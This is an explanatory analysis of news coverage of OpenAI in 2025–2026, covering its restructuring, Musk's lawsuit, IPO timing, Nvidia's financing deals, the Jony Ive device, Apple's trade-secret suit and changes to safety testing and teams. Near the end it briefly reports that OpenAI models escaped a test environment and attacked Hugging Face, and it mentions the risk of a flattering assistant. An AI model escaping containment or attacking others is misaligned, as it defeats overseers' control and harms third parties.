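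Critics replied that the charity had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price would have left it with more than half the shares. The disagreement depends on how successful people expect OpenAI to be. Under the old terms, the charity collected whatever was left after investors reached their caps, whether an enormous sum or nothing. Now it shares in any success, but it gave up most of the extreme upside. The charity also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That returns some of the upside, though OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

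The argument about safety is harder to settle. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Axios that OpenAI had led the industry in "subordinating safety concerns" since November 2023. He objected to the existing arrangement as much as to the new one, and he offered no measure for fairly comparing OpenAI with other companies.

The 2019 paperwork gives the critics better evidence. It required investors to accept that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. A public benefit corporation must advance its mission and also consider the interests of shareholders and others, which appears to be a weaker commitment to the mission.

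The Foundation still controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the business. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", and his Delaware counterpart did not object to the deal.

The Foundation's oversight depends largely on whether it would ever overrule the company. Under the October 2025 arrangement, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, which OpenAI said would avoid "fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer, the same role Microsoft briefly had at the charity. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The formal safeguards are real, but the overlap makes a clash like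 the one in 2023 much less likely, and the critics are right to see that as a loss of independence.

### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38m in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to surrender up to $180bn in "ill-gotten gains", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

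Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The verdict therefore leaves the restructuring in place but does not vindicate it. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

Three weeks later OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. The company said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

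OpenAI may also be having trouble raising money. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), and is trying to raise up to $20bn privately at a valuation of $1.25tn. In September it had wanted $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. A listing would require OpenAI to publish audited accounts and its most important contracts, which might finally document the 49 per cent figure.

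## Reporting on commercial projects: Nvidia, the Jony Ive device and safety testing

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $100bn in OpenAI. The companies announced the deal before they had a final contract, whereas Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was binding but confidential.

Bradshaw and two colleagues wrote an article about the proposed investment that month, but the terms below come from a separate FT news report with no byline, which The Irish Times republished as *Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI* (2025).

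### A contract that did not exist yet

OpenAI planned to install up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, using 4mn to 5mn Nvidia chips. Data centre capacity is measured by the electricity it draws, and the FT compared 10 gigawatts to the output of 10 nuclear reactors. Nvidia would buy OpenAI shares in stages, paying the first $10bn once the first gigawatt was running. At OpenAI's $500bn valuation, that would buy about 2 per cent of the company. Later payments would buy shares at the price at the time.

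Several details came from unnamed people. One told the FT that Nvidia would pay in cash. A person close to OpenAI told Reuters that Nvidia would get no voting power (Nellis, 2025, *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal*).

The FT report warned that many details were uncertain, but its claim that "the contract ensures" Nvidia a central place in OpenAI's products for years was too strong. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had only a letter of intent. They still had not signed a final agreement in December, according to Fortune (2025).

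### Circular financing, one gigawatt at a time

Critics quickly called the deal circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The bank UBS published figures that show how this would work, in UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* It put the total cost of one gigawatt at $50bn to $60bn. Taking the lower figure:

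1. OpenAI and its partners spend $50bn on a one-gigawatt data centre.
2. Nvidia receives $35bn of that for chips and other equipment.
3. Nvidia puts $10bn into OpenAI in exchange for shares.

Nvidia records $35bn in sales, but its cash rises by only $25bn, before the cost of making the chips. It also owns $10bn of OpenAI shares. OpenAI still has to find the other $40bn elsewhere. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, citing Reuters, gives the same figures and attributes the $50bn and $35bn to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

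In the best-known criticism in the FT report, MIT professor Michael Cusumano called the investment "kind of a wash" because Nvidia would put in $100bn and OpenAI would buy $100bn or more of its chips. UBS's figures complicate that criticism. On its numbers, ten gigawatts would bring Nvidia $350bn in sales, or $3.50 for every dollar it invested. Most of the money would have to come from sources other than Nvidia, and the main question is whether OpenAI could raise it.

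The FT's own numbers are hard to fit with this. Its source said only that OpenAI would spend "more than $100 billion" on Nvidia chips, and the paper reported an Nvidia estimate of up to $400bn for all ten gigawatts, or $40bn per gigawatt. By August 2026, Nvidia was using a figure of $50bn to $60bn per gigawatt.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia's money would pay for Nvidia's chips. The FT reported that it could partly fund them, but Nvidia told the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of Nvidia products, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears*. The distinction doesn't matter much, because if OpenAI spends Nvidia's $10bn on buildings, it has $10bn more of its own money left for chips.

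Circular deals aren't necessarily bad. Max Kettner, a strategist at HSBC, told Axios that they were "the nature of business" and that Nvidia could simply stop if spending went too far. The usual cautionary example is Cisco, which lent money in the 1990s to telecoms companies that built far more capacity than anyone needed. UBS thought the comparison was weak because Nvidia would pay only as OpenAI made progress, whereas the telecoms commitments were fixed. It also estimated that one gigawatt would account for at most 13 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 revenue. Its point about staged payments was a good one, though UBS had reason to be reassuring because it was recommending AI shares to its clients at the time.

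### From investment to guarantee

The staged plan never went ahead in its original form. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead put $30bn into its latest funding round.

In July, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250bn for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio. It was also considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350bn of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 per cent that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default jumped.

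The companies signed a smaller deal on 17 August. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reported that Nvidia capped its "aggregate payment obligation" at $105bn in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days before the signing, the Journal had reported a cut to below $120bn. The July reports described an option that Nvidia was weighing, so the lower final figure does not mean they were wrong, but the filing is the better source for what Nvidia owes.

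SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, will build the Ohio campus, and OpenAI will lease it for up to 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover certain lease and power payments and guarantee the value of some of the buildings and equipment. This should lower SB Energy's borrowing costs. In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase. It is also investing $1.5bn in SB Energy. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, out of an eventual 8 gigawatts.

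The $105bn guarantee carries a very different risk from the 2025 plan to invest $100bn, despite the similar amounts. Nvidia would have made that investment as OpenAI grew. It pays nothing under the guarantee if OpenAI succeeds, but could have to pay a great deal if OpenAI fails, just when its OpenAI shares would be worth least and it would lose a major customer. UBS's argument about staged payments doesn't cover this risk. Jay Goldberg, an analyst who is unusually pessimistic about Nvidia, had compared the 2025 investment to "having your parents co-sign on your first mortgage", which describes the Ohio deal much better.

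Hong presents Huang as disputing the charge of circular financing, but the quoted statement is only that Nvidia was "securing long-lived infrastructure" for its computing systems. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* is plainer about the commercial motive, stating that the company wants land, power and buildings "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories".

### The device with no screen

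OpenAI's need for computing power also appears in the FT's October 2025 article on its hardware plans. OpenAI had bought io, Jony Ive's hardware company, for $6.5bn that May. Bradshaw and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Ive were working on a palm-sized device without a screen, which would take in sound and images from its surroundings and answer requests. It would sit on a desk or table, but its owner could also carry it. One person said it would be "always on" instead of waiting for a command, and that its sensors would collect data all day to build up the assistant's "memory".

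People familiar with the plans said that three unsolved problems could delay the release:

- **Personality.** The assistant had to speak up only when useful and know when to stop. A person close to the project said it could not be "too sycophantic", meaning too flattering, or too direct.
- **Privacy.** The article lists this as an obstacle but says little more about it. The difficulty is easy to guess, since a device that is always listening and watching also records visitors who never agreed to it.
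- **Computing power.** A person close to Ive said OpenAI was "struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT, let alone an AI device". The Nvidia deal, announced two weeks earlier, would not have helped before the second half of 2026.

A person close to OpenAI replied that these were normal parts of developing a product. OpenAI and LoveFrom, Ive's design group, declined to comment.

Both anonymous sources had an interest in how the problems were described. The person close to Ive attributed them to a shortage at OpenAI, and according to the article, the remaining obstacles were in the software and infrastructure, not in the hardware that Ive's team had developed. The person close to OpenAI had good reason to play the problems down. The two accounts are still compatible, because normal problems can also delay a launch.

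Altman came close to agreeing in public. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's Digital Assistant Device* that Altman said "hardware is hard" and that it would "take a while" at an event the same week, though he did not mention the FT's report. Ive described a different difficulty from a lack of computing power, saying at the event that his team had 15 to 20 compelling product ideas and that the challenge was choosing among them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

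The FT article's warning about delay has proved accurate. It said OpenAI was pushing for a launch in 2026, but by February of that year the earliest date was February 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). It is unclear from the new date which of the three problems, if any, caused the delay.

Later reports have mostly matched the description too. In July, Bloomberg's sources described a screen-free speaker that would draw on its owner's emails and have moving parts to make it seem alive (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*). New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use* describes a battery-powered puck with a hole through the middle, priced at $300 to $400. MacRumors had earlier reported $200 to $300. All these details come from leaks, and OpenAI could still change them.

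### Apple goes to court

The paragraph about hiring now looks like the most important part of the FT article. The io purchase had brought in more than 20 former Apple hardware employees, and OpenAI had recruited at least a dozen more Apple device experts that year. The reporters took the second figure from public LinkedIn profiles.

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information (Law360, *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). Apple says OpenAI questioned job candidates from Apple about secret projects and asked them to bring prototypes to interviews. It also alleges that the two former employees coached new recruits on avoiding scrutiny when they left Apple. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

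The FT article did not suggest theft, and hiring a rival's staff is not evidence of it. But the lawsuit has become a serious threat to the project. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for faster access to evidence and let Apple question three individuals and company representatives under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) stresses that the order did not decide whether Apple's allegations were true.

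OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Later that month he ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

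OpenAI has made a similar accusation. It told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple and asked for time to investigate, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Both sides' claims are still allegations.

### Days instead of months

The only safety issues in the device article are product problems, namely an assistant that flatters people or records too much. The FT's news report on the Nvidia deal doesn't mention safety, even though it quotes Altman saying that the new computing power would help create "new AI breakthroughs". Safety was the main subject of an FT report of 11 April 2025, but nothing links Bradshaw to it.

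The FT reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers, after allowing months in the past. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* notes that GPT-4 had been tested for six months. A current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

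OpenAI replied that efficiencies and automation explained the shorter time, according to Keegan, in *FT*. It thus accepted that testing had become shorter and disputed only the reason. Automation could let testers do the same work faster, but this doesn't fully answer the report, because the FT's sources also said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time and money on reducing the risks.

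People inside a project can reliably describe its deadlines, its staffing and what their colleagues worry about. When eight of them agree and the company concedes the main fact, readers have good reason to believe them. But their accounts don't establish how safe a model is, since a model tested for only a week could be harmless and six months of testing could still miss something dangerous. Neither OpenAI's remark about automation nor a tester's alarm settles the question. OpenAI would have to show what the tests found, and ideally run both the long and short versions on the same model to see whether the short one missed anything.

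### Who runs safety at OpenAI

In 2026 the reporting turned from how long OpenAI tested its models to who was responsible for the work. In February Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other jobs. The team had promoted OpenAI's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, decided to leave in July as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president.

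The FT reported in August that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Achiam had also left by then, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A source told Axios that people saw the summer's wider wave of executive departures as an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. This account deserves very little weight because the source was anonymous, named no particular failure and may well have been speaking for those who stayed.

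A few days later, in its most disputed report, the FT said that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The FT did not withdraw its report.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The FT said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson described much the same arrangement and added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. So the dispute is mostly about whether a team still exists once its work is divided by subject. Constantin objected that no single team now has an overview. Jain presumably has one, but one executive can't do the work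 of a dedicated team.

The report was more alarming because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, weeks before the reorganisation. That incident is far better evidence about safety than any organisation chart, because it concerns what the models did. But it does not show that the reorganisation made them more dangerous, since it happened first.

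In October OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, alleging a "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right, the FT may struggle to find more people willing to talk about how OpenAI tests its models, as eight have already done.
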